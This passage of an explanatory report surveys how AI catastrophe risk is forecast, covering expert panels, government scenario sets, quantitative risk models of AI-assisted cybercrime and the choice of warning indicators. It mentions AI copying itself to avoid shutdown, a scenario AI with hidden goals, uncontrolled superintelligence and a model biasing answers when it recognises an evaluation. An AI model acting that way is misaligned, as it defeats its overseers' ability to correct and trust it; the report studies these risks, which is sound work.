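The superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on short-term questions about politics and economics, and may know too little about AI to notice when it stops behaving like earlier overhyped technologies. Their defenders can reply that an AI catastrophe also depends on wars, governments and the practical difficulty of killing very large numbers of people, and that AI researchers have no special knowledge of these subjects. Neither group is expert in the whole problem, so when their answers differ this much, organisers should publish them separately. A combined number depends mostly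 on how many people they recruited from each group.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk and asked them to find out why. Its report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, describes this "adversarial collaboration". The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The 11 "concerned" participants were all domain experts, recommended by members of the effective altruism community and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Both groups read background material, debated online and on video calls, and revised their forecasts over eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

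They forecast the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. The term meant human extinction or a collapse that left either fewer than a million people or a world economy of under $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. An AI takeover that left most people alive and the economy running would not count. The table shows the median forecasts that the Forecasting Research Institute reported.

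| Question | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI that outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Year in which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

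The concerned group's estimate was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and still about 170 times at the end. Many participants said the arguments they had heard were not why they changed their forecasts. Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the remaining gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

Both groups expected very capable AI to arrive, but they disagreed about how soon it would be far better than people at everything, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Their estimates were close when the question covered a thousand years and used a broader definition of harm that included major population declines and very low well-being. The sceptics thought severe harm was fairly likely, but expected it to take much longer.

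Part of the disagreement came from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group thought of the many large mammals that died out after humans arrived. The concerned participants were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. The sceptics are right that such arguments often fail, because one wrong step can be enough to break them, but forecasters who rely on precedent will be slow to recognise something unprecedented.

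The participants then looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's forecasts for 2100. One of the strongest was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown without human help. The sceptics said such a demonstration would persuade them more than theory had, and the concerned group would worry less if years passed without one. Near-term economic effects, which people often bring up in debates about AI risk, were not strong cruxes.

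Even so, the participants expected one of the best cruxes to close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap. No single question could be expected to do much better, because if two people would agree after every possible result, and they agree now on how likely each result is, they must already agree about the risk.

The Institute chose these 22 people because they disagreed, so their estimates do not represent what typical experts think. But the exercise shows that two groups may still disagree after weeks of careful discussion, and that a panel's average can fall between two camps without describing the view of either.

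### What to check before comparing two panels

Summaries often leave out the definitions, so it helps to start with the questionnaire. The most important thing to check is usually the threshold for a catastrophe: how many deaths or dollars count, whether other harms count, and whether losses can add up over several years. The forecasts also need the same end date and assumptions about AI progress and government policy to be comparable.

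The reader should also check whether the published figures are means or medians, and whether panellists typed a percentage, chose odds or divided points among categories. It also matters how the organisers found their experts and how many declined to take part. If a report gives results by type of expert, comparing those is better than comparing the overall averages.

Some gaps remain after these checks. The tournament's 30 AI specialists put the median probability of an AI catastrophe at 5% by 2050 and 12% by 2100, while LEAP's experts put it at 2% and 5%. Both panels used the same threshold and end dates, and all four figures are medians that don't assume a particular scenario. But the panels answered almost four years apart and included different people, so the lower figures could mean that experts have become less worried or that LEAP recruited less worried experts.

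## How structured scenarios are built and used

A government can describe several ways in which AI might develop and check whether its plans would work in each. It can do this without first deciding which panel is right about the odds of a catastrophe. The UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which gives ministers and officials scientific advice, has done this twice for 2030. *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) presents five scenarios that GO-Science staff developed in 2023, and *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) replaced them in June 2026.

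### Choosing what to vary

Scenario builders first choose a question and a date. GO-Science asked how the most capable AI systems might develop by 2030 and what this would mean for the UK. The date needs to be far enough away for the scenarios to differ, but near enough to rule some outcomes out.

The builders then list the factors that could shape the answer. Every scenario includes the important factors that are fairly predictable. In 2023, for example, GO-Science assumed in all its scenarios that frontier AI (the most capable general systems) would keep improving and that a few companies would stay at or near the front. Important factors that are hard to predict become the "critical uncertainties", which vary between scenarios.

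More than 70 experts from universities, industry and government contributed to the 2023 work. GO-Science started with 27 uncertain factors, such as the supply of computing power and the level of conflict in the world, and grouped them into five: AI's capability, access to it, its safety, how much people use it, and global cooperation. It described two extremes for each of the five. For access, these were a few big companies controlling the best models and start-ups and volunteers running their own.

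Grouping keeps the work manageable but can hide differences. In 2023, "use" covered both how widely people adopt AI and how it affects their jobs, although a country could adopt AI widely and have few redundancies. GO-Science separated adoption from job effects in 2026.

### The two-by-two grid

The simplest way to turn uncertainties into scenarios is to keep only two. The builders use them as the axes of a two-by-two grid and write a story for each of the four boxes. Readers can easily remember four stories and see how they differ. But the two axes need to be fairly independent. If a team chose "pace of AI progress" and "investment in AI", it would struggle to write a believable story about very fast progress with hardly any investment.

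In July 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank, published *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, a survey of about 350 foreign-policy experts that used a grid with two axes. One axis is how many actors will be able to build frontier AI in 2035, from two or three to dozens of states and other groups. The other is how coherent the rules for AI will be. The experts placed 2035 on each axis with a slider from 0 to 100.

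Respondents largely agreed about the coherence of the rules, with more than 80% scoring it below 50 and a median score of 29. They split over how many actors will build frontier AI. A few actors were expected by 46% and many by 54%, and only 10% chose a score between 40 and 60. CFR suggests that one camp expects better AI to keep requiring huge amounts of data and computing power, while the other expects cheaper methods. Planners can therefore investigate how the cost of building frontier AI is changing.

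An expert's position on the grid is not a probability. If every expert saw a 60% chance of fragmented rules, they might all put their sliders on the fragmented side, and a careless reader would conclude that fragmentation was certain.

CFR also asked what would change the experts' answers. More than 70% thought that a binding treaty or a serious AI accident would make the rules more coherent. In its summary, CFR wrote that over 70% called an accident the "most likely trigger for change". That is a different claim, because an expert can expect an accident to have a large effect and still think it unlikely. The survey also found that 43% expected a treaty to leave frontier AI in fewer hands. CFR suggests they were thinking of Cold War arms control, which tried to limit the number of nuclear powers.

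### From 729 combinations to a handful

Two axes leave out a lot. A team that wants to vary more factors can use general morphological analysis, a method for working out which values of several factors could occur together. Suppose there are six factors and each can be low, medium or high. The number of combinations is

3⁶ = 729

Nobody could write or read 729 stories, and judging each combination separately would take weeks. The analysts judge pairs of values instead. Six factors form 15 pairs, and each pair of factors has nine pairs of values, so there are 135 judgements to make. Suppose the team decides that low adoption of AI cannot occur together with mass job losses. The other four factors can still take any value, so this one decision removes

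3⁴ = 81

combinations and leaves 648. Ruling out a second pair, from two other factors, removes another 72 and leaves 576. (It would have removed 81, but nine had already gone.) The team continues until the list is short enough to discuss.

The drawback is that one bad judgement also removes 81 futures, and the finished set doesn't show that they are missing. It therefore makes sense to rule out only pairs that are close to contradictory, and to publish the reasons.

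In 2023 GO-Science started with five factors, each with two extremes, which gave 32 combinations. Pairwise checks reduced these to 13, and experts then voted for the final five. The experts were choosing a diverse and interesting set, so a scenario's selection is not evidence that it is likely. GO-Science then replaced the extremes with scores from 1 to 5 and worked out what would have to happen before 2030 to produce each scenario.

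### The 2023 scenarios

All five scenarios are unpleasant. In "Unpredictable Advanced AI", powerful models that anyone can download cause accidents and help criminals. In "AI Disrupts the Workforce", companies automate jobs and the public turns against them. In "AI 'Wild West'", there are many moderately capable systems, some designed for crime. In "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge", a system spreads through the economy although it may be too general for anyone to test fully. In "AI Disappoints", progress is slow and investors lose interest.

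GO-Science deliberately left out benign futures. Officials were going to test their own policies against the scenarios, so the scenarios included no new UK government action, which most of the experts thought a good outcome would require. This is sensible for a stress test, but it makes the set a poor guide to what will probably happen. For example, none of the five scenarios scored above 3 out of 5 for global cooperation.

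GO-Science prepared the scenarios quickly for the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. It also warned that it might have missed some evidence and that parts of the scenarios could soon become dated.

### The 2026 update

Parts of the scenarios did become dated. The low end of the 2023 capability scale described AI that could only respond to requests under human supervision, but by 2026 AI agents were carrying out long tasks on their own. GO-Science cites METR's estimate that the length of software tasks AI could complete about half the time grew from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. Investment had also soared, and Chinese companies had taken the lead in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

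The new set has three capability trajectories. By 2030, AI outperforms people at a minority of mental tasks, matches most people at most of them, or outperforms experts at virtually all of them. Five scenarios follow from these, each with a score from 1 (low) to 5 (high) on six uncertainties:

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
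| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The first two scenarios have equally capable AI. In Slow Burn, businesses use it cautiously and defences mostly hold. In Open Frontier, cheap open-weight models spread everywhere, attackers generally outpace defenders, and operators occasionally lose control of AI systems. The next two scenarios also have the same level of AI capability as each other. In Augmented Growth, people still direct most work and unemployment stays stable. In Transformation Economy, two US companies dominate, and only half of the workers who lose their jobs to AI find new ones. These pairings are the best feature of the new set, because a reader can see how much the outcomes depend on things other than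 AI's capability.

In Take-Off, the leading AI system has developed hidden goals during training. It controls critical systems, and its operators dismiss the warning signs because they are racing against China.

Several scores changed from the 2023 versions. Transformation Economy, formerly AI Disrupts the Workforce, rose from 3 to 5 on adoption, since AI can't replace workers on a large scale unless many firms use it. Take-Off absorbed much of Unpredictable Advanced AI, which had overlapped with Knife's Edge, and its safety score fell from 4 to 1. Open Frontier replaced Wild West, and its capability score fell from 3 to 1 to represent a slowdown. But a 1 on the new scale still means AI considerably better than the systems of mid-2026, so readers shouldn't compare scores across the two sets too literally. The scores are also rough, and GO-Science gives Slow Burn a 3 for access in the narrative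 but a 2 in its list of changes.

GO-Science added the Augmented Growth scenario to balance risks with opportunities. It fits awkwardly with the rule against including UK policy, because its high security depends partly on safety standards set by allies such as the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes the UK. A department that used this scenario to test a proposal for international standards would be starting from a world where similar standards had already worked.

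### Testing a policy

To stress-test a policy, officials take each scenario and ask what would help the policy, what would make it fail and who would lose out. They then look for changes that help in several scenarios.

Suppose a health ministry plans to let one company's AI handle all hospital appointments. In the Slow Burn scenario, the plan works, but staff have to check the bookings and the savings are modest. In Open Frontier, the ministry has plenty of cheap alternatives, but a cyberattack could stop appointments across the country. In Transformation Economy, the supplier may be one of two foreign companies with no other serious competitors, so it can raise its prices. In Take-Off, the ministry can't be sure what the system is really doing. A contract that makes it easy to change supplier would help in Open Frontier and might help in Transformation Economy. Keeping enough trained staff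 to run bookings by hand would help in almost all of the scenarios. The ministry can do both without deciding which future is most likely.

GO-Science recommends two other exercises. In "backcasting", officials describe the future they want and work backwards to find the steps that would lead there. They can also introduce shocks, such as a policy that fails or a trend that stops. In one of GO-Science's examples, leading technology companies suddenly lose their usual ability to catch up with any rival.

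The UK's Department of Health and Social Care has adapted three of the scenarios: Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It extended them further into the future and interviewed clinicians, regulators and AI specialists about whether the scenarios were credible. It dropped the two slower scenarios because it wanted to treat advanced AI as a given. This focuses the discussion, but the department can no longer use the exercise to identify plans that would fail if AI improves less than expected.

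### The OECD's four speeds

Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, an OECD paper, mainly vary the pace of AI progress. By 2030 it has stalled, slowed, continued or accelerated:

| Trajectory | What AI can do in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Tasks that take a person hours, with substantial human help |
| Progress slows | Well-defined tasks that take hours or days |
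| Progress continues | Many professional computer tasks that take a month |
| Progress accelerates | Most or all mental tasks, as well as or better than people |

The paper gives arguments for and against each trajectory. It also has eight variants in which particular abilities develop differently, such as "Forgetful AI", which cannot retain much of what it learns on the job. It does not include separate stories about jobs, ownership or war. This makes the trajectories easier to compare with data on AI progress than the UK scenarios are, but a ministry would have to work out the social consequences itself. According to the OECD, the paper contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

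A small change in assumptions can separate one trajectory from the next. The OECD cites evidence that the length of software tasks AI can complete has doubled about every seven months. From late 2025 to mid-2030 is about 56 months, enough for eight doublings, which multiply the length by 2⁸ = 256. In the accelerating trajectory, each doubling happens 10% faster than the one before. If this means that each takes 10% less time, and the first takes seven months, then 15 doublings take

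7 × (1 − 0.9¹⁵) / (1 − 0.9) ≈ 56 months

and multiply the length by 2¹⁵, or about 33,000. Data from a year or two could hardly distinguish the two assumptions, yet they lead to very different worlds.

Hobbs and colleagues interviewed nine experts, who mostly expected progress to slow or continue but considered a wide range of outcomes plausible. The OECD assigned no probabilities because it judged the uncertainty too great. The OECD's evidence ended in October 2025, and AI has improved too much since then for progress to stop at that level, though it could still stop at a higher one.

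### Acting out a scenario

People who read a scenario alone may miss how others would react to it. In a role-playing exercise, organisers give each participant a part, such as a president or the head of an AI company. The players respond to an opening situation, an umpire decides what their moves lead to, and everyone then discusses the result. Intelligence Rising is one such game about the race to build advanced AI. In 2024 its facilitators reviewed 43 sessions and reported that races between players were destabilising and that avoiding catastrophe depended heavily on cooperation. The game's designers chose its rules, so these findings show what could go wrong but not how often it would.

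There is some evidence that acting out a conflict improves predictions about it. In a 2005 study of eight real conflicts, Kesten Green found that students who played the parties predicted the actual decision about 60% of the time, compared with about 30% for game theorists who only thought about the conflicts. Role-playing may be useful for AI risks that depend on a few leaders' choices, though the study's conflicts had little in common with an AI catastrophe.

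Discussion exercises need less preparation, because participants explore a scenario together without playing parts. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, held one on AI and national security in Ottawa on 26 March 2025 with Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, reports that about 30 security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives spent a day discussing futures for 2030. They had received a background paper in advance.

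The paper combined five rates of AI progress, two levels of human control and three possible numbers of leading developers, which gave 30 combinations, and the organisers chose five scenarios. In the first, AI stalls, and in the second, it comes close to human level. The other three involve superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. In the third scenario, humans control two or more superintelligent systems, in the fourth they control a single system, and in the fifth there are one or more systems that nobody controls. The organisers thought controllable superintelligence was very unlikely by 2030, but included it because some companies and governments are aiming for it.

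The discussions raised dangers that would not appear in a list of AI capabilities. Participants who considered the stall concluded that the spread of existing AI alone could transform national security. Others worried that people would forget how to run essential systems by hand. In the scenario where only the US has superintelligence, the group saw nuclear war as the main risk, because a rival might strike before the gap grew too wide. They added that even a false belief that someone had superintelligence could start a conflict. The group that discussed uncontrolled AI noted that destroying the world's electronics to stop it could cause mass starvation.

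The exercise also exposed the participants' own assumptions. They debated the benefits as well as the dangers of the US controlling the only superintelligence, but identified no benefits when China controlled it, and some called that the worst thing that could happen. Several assumed that Canada's alliance with the US would protect it, which a security official would do well to question before relying on it.

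The main conclusion, that governments should prepare for superintelligence within five years, is less informative because the organisers had deliberately favoured extreme and neglected scenarios, and five of the seven reported discussions were about superintelligence. Participants could explain what preparation might involve, but the exercise could not show how urgent that preparation was compared with other work.

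### Why vivid detail misleads

GO-Science describes scenarios as "compelling stories" that help people understand what it would feel like to live in a future world. Details make a story more convincing, but each one also makes the whole scenario less probable, as each step does in a futures wheel. The Take-Off scenario, for example, requires hidden AI goals, an arms race and mass unemployment all at once.

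Even professionals can judge a detailed scenario more likely than a broader event that includes it. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the US and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. The second event is a special case of the first, but its average estimate was about three times as high (0.47% against 0.14%). The invasion gave people a reason for the break in relations, which made it easier to imagine.

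Working through several scenarios doesn't necessarily stop people from overestimating how likely each one is. The psychologist Philip Tetlock reported in 2005 that experts who worked through detailed scenarios raised their probability estimates for so many outcomes that the estimates added up to more than 100%. People can also give more weight to the kinds of outcome they picture most vividly. Members of the public who discussed the UK's 2023 scenarios found AI's risks easier to imagine than its benefits.

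Practitioners reply that each story stands for a whole family of futures. GO-Science expects the real future to mix elements of all five scenarios, and nobody there thinks Take-Off will happen exactly as written. A minister may also ignore a table of uncertainties but remember a story about a hospital. This is a good defence as long as nobody uses the story to estimate a probability. (Some scenarios, such as *AI 2027*, do make dated predictions, which people can check later.)

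### How a small set can narrow thinking

Five scenarios can cover only a few possibilities. With six factors and five possible scores for each, the 2026 scale allows 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. Most differ too little to matter, but the scenarios omit some important ones. The UK scenarios generally assume that more capable AI leads to wider use, and GO-Science admits that this could be wrong. Laws, costs or public hostility might keep use low even if AI outperforms experts, but no scenario covers this case.

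GO-Science wants the scenarios to be a shared baseline across government. Departments can coordinate more easily if they all plan for the same futures, but they will also share the same blind spots. The OECD's trajectories run from slow to fast, so a busy reader may treat the middle two as the forecast and ignore the outer two.

It helps if planners write down their own ideas before reading the official scenarios, as with lists of risks from AI agents. GO-Science encourages departments to develop more specific versions of these scenarios, as the health department did, but starting from the official set will probably still influence what they write.

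### Whether scenarios change decisions

GO-Science reports that departments have used its scenarios widely. This shows that there is demand for them, but not that they changed any policy. The health department describes how it adapted the scenarios and what they were for, but does not name a decision that changed as a result.

Better evidence comes from outside AI. In 2015 Shardul Phadnis and colleagues published three field experiments on how experts judge long-term investments. The experts became more favourable to an investment after seeing a scenario in which it was useful, and less favourable after seeing one in which it wasn't. Those who used several scenarios came to prefer more flexible investments. Scenarios can therefore change professional judgement. This can help, because planners usually want flexibility under uncertainty, but it also means that whoever chooses the scenarios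 can push the experts towards a particular investment. The experiments did not show whether the new judgements led to better results.

### What scenarios can't rank

A government can't tell which risk to address first from a set of scenarios without probabilities. GO-Science argues that calculating probabilities cannot resolve this kind of uncertainty, and many practitioners fear that if they published probabilities, planners would prepare only for the most likely future. Cass-Beggs and da Mota add that even a 5% chance that AI will reach or exceed human level within five years would be too serious to ignore.

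However, their argument is persuasive if the probability is 5%, but at one in a million most governments would reasonably spend the money elsewhere.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota distinguish "no regrets" measures, which help in most or all scenarios (such as better cyber defences), from "necessary bets", which matter mainly in one (such as an enforceable global ban on superintelligence). They recommend pursuing both as soon as possible because they judge that the burden of acting now is small compared with the possible harm. This argument is convincing for no-regrets measures, and scenarios are a good way to find them. But governments do not have the resources to make every bet, and some bets, including a global ban, would mean giving up large benefits if the danger turned out to be small.

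A rough probability can be enough to decide. Suppose a measure costs £1 billion and would prevent £50 billion of damage, but only in one scenario. Its expected benefit exceeds its cost if that scenario has more than a 2% chance of happening. Ministers don't need to know whether the chance is 5% or 20%, but they need some reason beyond the story itself to think it is above 2%.

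## Breaking a scenario into estimable steps and warning indicators

Analysts can put a rough probability on a scenario by splitting it into steps and estimating each one. The result is a risk model, a causal chain that runs from a starting point (such as a criminal gang with a capable AI system) to a harm of a stated size. A risk model needs both a scenario and numerical estimates, but *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) found that AI researchers have often produced the two in separate projects.

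The method was developed in nuclear power. In 1966 experts recognised that a meltdown in a large reactor could breach the barriers around it, so regulators had to argue that such accidents were improbable enough. According to *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, an adviser to the first big study asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" The study appeared in 1975 to intense criticism, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission partly rejected its findings in 1979. But its assumptions were explicit, so reviewers could challenge particular data and choices, which they couldn't do with a statement like "severe accidents are very unlikely".

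### A ransomware example

Suppose that gangs make 200 ransomware attempts a year against companies in one region, locking their files and demanding payment. If 5% of attempts succeed and each success costs $2 million, the expected annual loss is

200 × 0.05 × $2 million = $20 million

If AI doubles the attempts and raises the success rate to 8%, the expected loss is

400 × 0.08 × $2 million = $64 million

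Few people could judge directly whether AI would raise an attack's success rate to 8% or 12%. The modeller therefore splits the attack into steps that must all succeed, and estimates the chance of each one given that the earlier steps succeeded.

| Step | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| The gang gets into the network | 50% | 64% |
| It spreads without being caught | 40% | 50% |
| It locks the important files | 50% | 50% |
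| The company has no working backup | 50% | 50% |
| All four | 5% | 8% |

Some steps can be done in more than one way. If the gang can try to get in using both a fake email and a software flaw, and each has an independent 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.7 × 0.7) = 51%. Larger models are often Bayesian networks, diagrams whose arrows show which probabilities depend on which others.

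The steps also show where a defence would help most. If only 10% of companies lacked a working backup, the success rate with AI would fall from 8% to 1.6%, and the expected loss would fall to about $13 million, which is less than the expected loss before AI.

The same multiplication makes it hard to prove that a system is safe. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examined part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release. That part had seven components, all of which had to hold. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, a developer would need 99.3% confidence in each component, since 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95. Several separate arguments for the same claim could make the target easier to reach.

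### Ranges and linked steps

Suppose each of the three inputs could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. With AI, there might be 200 to 800 attempts, a success rate of 4% to 16%, and a loss of $1 million to $4 million per success. Multiplying the lowest values gives a loss of $8 million a year, and multiplying the highest gives $512 million.

All three inputs are unlikely to be at the same extreme unless something links them. Modellers usually run a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a value for each input, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times. If these are 90% ranges and the inputs are independent and log-normally distributed, so that each is as likely to halve as to double, then 90% of the results lie between about $19 million and $213 million. That range spans a factor of 11, compared with a factor of four for each input. The average result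 is about $84 million rather than $64 million, because high draws raise the average more than low draws reduce it.

If the inputs rise and fall together, the 90% range is the full $8 million to $512 million, and the average is about $142 million. Some link is plausible, because more gangs will join in when attacks succeed more often and pay better.

Links between steps can mislead too. Suppose that the 50% and 40% in the "without AI" column were averages across all companies, half of them careless and half careful. A gang gets into 90% of careless companies and could spread through 70% of them, but both figures are 10% for careful companies. Multiplying the averages gives 20% for the two steps together. The true figure is

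(0.5 × 0.9 × 0.7) + (0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1) = 32%

This raises the overall success rate from 5% to 8%, so ignoring the link causes an error as large as AI's whole effect on the success rate in the example.

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) reduce this problem by asking experts about each step assuming the previous one succeeded. But their models do not let the number of attackers depend on the chance of success. In the discussion of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, one of the modellers explained that representing such links would mean asking experts for still more numbers. The number of pairs grows quickly, from 10 with five inputs to 45 with ten. Jackson and colleagues accept this as a good reason to keep models small, but they consider independence a poor assumption for AI. A system that is good at writing malicious software is probably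 also good at helping it avoid detection.

### Who can estimate the steps

Murray and colleagues start by estimating the risk without AI from past attacks and published statistics. To test their review process, they falsified three of the twelve probabilities in a model before sending it to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This result is reassuring, though it comes from only one reviewer.

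They then ask experts how AI would change each number, using questions that refer to benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. For example, if a certain hacking puzzle were the hardest that an AI system could reliably solve, how likely would a gang using that system be to write working malicious software? Once experts have answered for several puzzles, analysts can use a new system's test results to update the model without consulting the panel again.

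At the workshop of 22 experts that Jackson and colleagues organised, participants said that useful estimates required deep knowledge of both AI and the risk in question, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. Few people have both, though more should as AI spreads. Participants suggested good general forecasters as a partial substitute, but left open whether these forecasters could judge how much an AI ability helps with one technical step of an attack.

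The third option was to have language models play the experts. Some participants distrusted this because it is new and there is little evidence that it works, but many wanted to test it because human panels are slow and expensive. Jackson and colleagues also warn of circularity, since the systems making the estimates are closely related to the ones being assessed. A more capable system might recognise why it is being questioned and give biased answers.

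### Nine models of cybercrime

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, used both human and simulated experts. They built nine risk models, covering scenarios that range from an amateur redirecting invoice payments to one state spying on another. Each model combines the number of attackers, the number of attempts per attacker per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success.

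Human experts estimated AI's effect in only one model, in which a gang of about ten people attacks small and medium-sized companies with ransomware. The researchers approached 43 specialists, of whom nine agreed to take part. Each expert had to estimate about ten inputs at five levels of AI ability, which meant up to 50 estimates, and give a range and reasons for each one. The experts followed the IDEA protocol, and superforecasters led the discussion.

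For the other eight models, the researchers had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five security specialists with different backgrounds. They also had it estimate the ransomware model, to compare its estimates with the human experts'. Its probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were as much as 70% lower. When the estimates were multiplied together, the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times as large with the experts' numbers as with Claude's.

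The simulated experts were also sometimes inconsistent. They expected less harm from AI that could solve a harder task, although their instructions said that it could solve all the easier ones too. The human experts also made mistakes. One gave a figure three times lower than the starting value without AI, apparently after overlooking that value.

In seven of the nine models, AI at the level of late 2025 raised expected losses, most for the amateur's invoice fraud. It lowered them for state espionage and for ransomware against large companies, partly because the simulated experts argued that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers. The experts also often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the starting estimates had, which removed some of the rare, very large losses and lowered the average.

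Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Their models assume that attackers can get around every safeguard and that defenders do not adapt, so the results estimate the risk AI might add if nobody responded. The simulated experts may also have underestimated the total risk in the eight models without human estimates, as they did in the ninth.

### Testing simulated experts

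Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, tested simulated panels on questions with known answers. Fritz also co-wrote the cybercrime study. They hid one AI agent's score on a hacking benchmark, showed the panel the other agents' scores, and asked for the missing one. Panels using GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 had average errors of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points across three benchmarks, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the average of the other scores. When they withheld the names of the agents and the benchmark, the estimates were mostly noise, so the panels had relied on prior information about AI systems. However, filling a gap in a table of scores is easier than predicting what criminals will do.

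Human experts are an uncertain standard for comparison. In an earlier study, two human panels estimated the chance that someone with AI help would succeed in developing malicious software, and their answers differed by 16.6 points on average. The GPT-5.1 panel's answers differed from those of one human panel by only 5 points.

Giving one model several personas adds little variety. Different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 points at first, but by only 0.5 after seeing a summary of one another's views. The same persona on different models differed by 4.8 points at first and 4.4 afterwards. Organisers who want a second opinion should therefore use a second model. They should also be wary of a panel's narrow ranges, since the panellists' ranges in the benchmark tests contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time.

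Organisers can easily rerun a simulated panel, which helps them find mistakes in the questions. In one test, panels gave oddly low estimates of ransom payments. Their written reasoning showed that most panellists had started from the average over all successful attacks, including those in which the victim paid nothing, but the question was about how much victims paid when they did pay. After Lorenz and Fritz clarified the question, the GPT-5.1 panel came within 6% of the human median.

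### Choosing warning indicators

A warning indicator is an observable event that analysts choose in advance because it would change their estimate of a later risk. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity estimated the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that killed 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3%, but it rose to 1.5% if AI gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems.

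Despite the fivefold increase, those abilities are worth little as an indicator if they will almost certainly never appear. An indicator's value of information is how much someone expects to gain from learning whether it appears. For a forecaster, that gain can be an improvement in the expected Brier score.

Suppose a forecaster gives a catastrophe a 10% chance, for an expected Brier score of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. She sees a 20% chance that a warning sign will appear by 2030. If it does, her estimate will rise to 30%, and if it doesn't, it will fall to 5%. Her expected score once she knows is

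(0.2 × 0.3 × 0.7) + (0.8 × 0.05 × 0.95) = 0.08

The value of information is 0.01, about 11% of the maximum, which is the value of an answer that would settle the matter and bring the score to zero. A more dramatic sign that would raise her estimate to 60%, but has only a 1% chance of appearing, is worth about 0.0025, a quarter as much.

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) used this idea to look for better questions about AI. A conditional tree starts with one possible event and branches according to whether it happens, with a new probability of the final outcome on each branch. The researchers, from the Forecasting Research Institute, interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. They asked each person for plausible events that would greatly change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. An event counted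 as plausible if it had at least a 10% chance of happening, in some cases assuming that an earlier event in the tree had happened.

The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters estimated the probability of each event and how the answer would change how likely they thought extinction was. The researchers compared 13 of these questions with the ten AI questions with the most forecasters on two forecasting platforms. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative (p = 0.025, so a gap this large would be unlikely if there were no real difference). For questions with later dates the ratio was eleven, but this was not statistically significant.

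The comparison is a little unfair to the platforms, whose users choose questions for many reasons besides learning about extinction. It also measures how much eight people expected to change their minds, and they may react differently if the event happens. Even the best question, about whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffective, had only 6.3% of the maximum value of information, compared with 0.28% for the best platform question.

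The superforecasters, who were relatively sceptical about AI risk, favoured questions about concrete harm, while the experts were more interested in what AI can do and whether it follows its developers' intentions. The samples were too small to be sure of this difference, but an organisation that asks only one group may choose indicators that would not persuade the other.

### Late warnings and missing pathways

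The superforecasters' most informative indicator is itself a disastrous event. A useful warning must also leave time to act, which a forecasting score doesn't measure.

Suppose a precaution costs $20 billion and would prevent $150 billion of damage. At a 10% chance of disaster, its expected benefit is only $15 billion, so a government would not buy it. If the government can wait for the forecaster's warning sign, it will buy the precaution only when the chance has risen to 30%. The sign is then worth

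0.2 × (0.3 × $150 billion − $20 billion) = $5 billion

A warning sign that appears one year before a disaster comes too late if the precaution takes three years to build, even if it is as informative as an earlier sign. Planners should decide in advance who will respond to each indicator and how long the response will take. Tests of AI abilities can give earlier warning than recorded harm, but a test stops giving warning once every new system passes it. Participants in the workshop generally wanted analysts to update their models when something important changes, such as the release of a much more capable system or a new kind of attack, rather than only on fixed dates.

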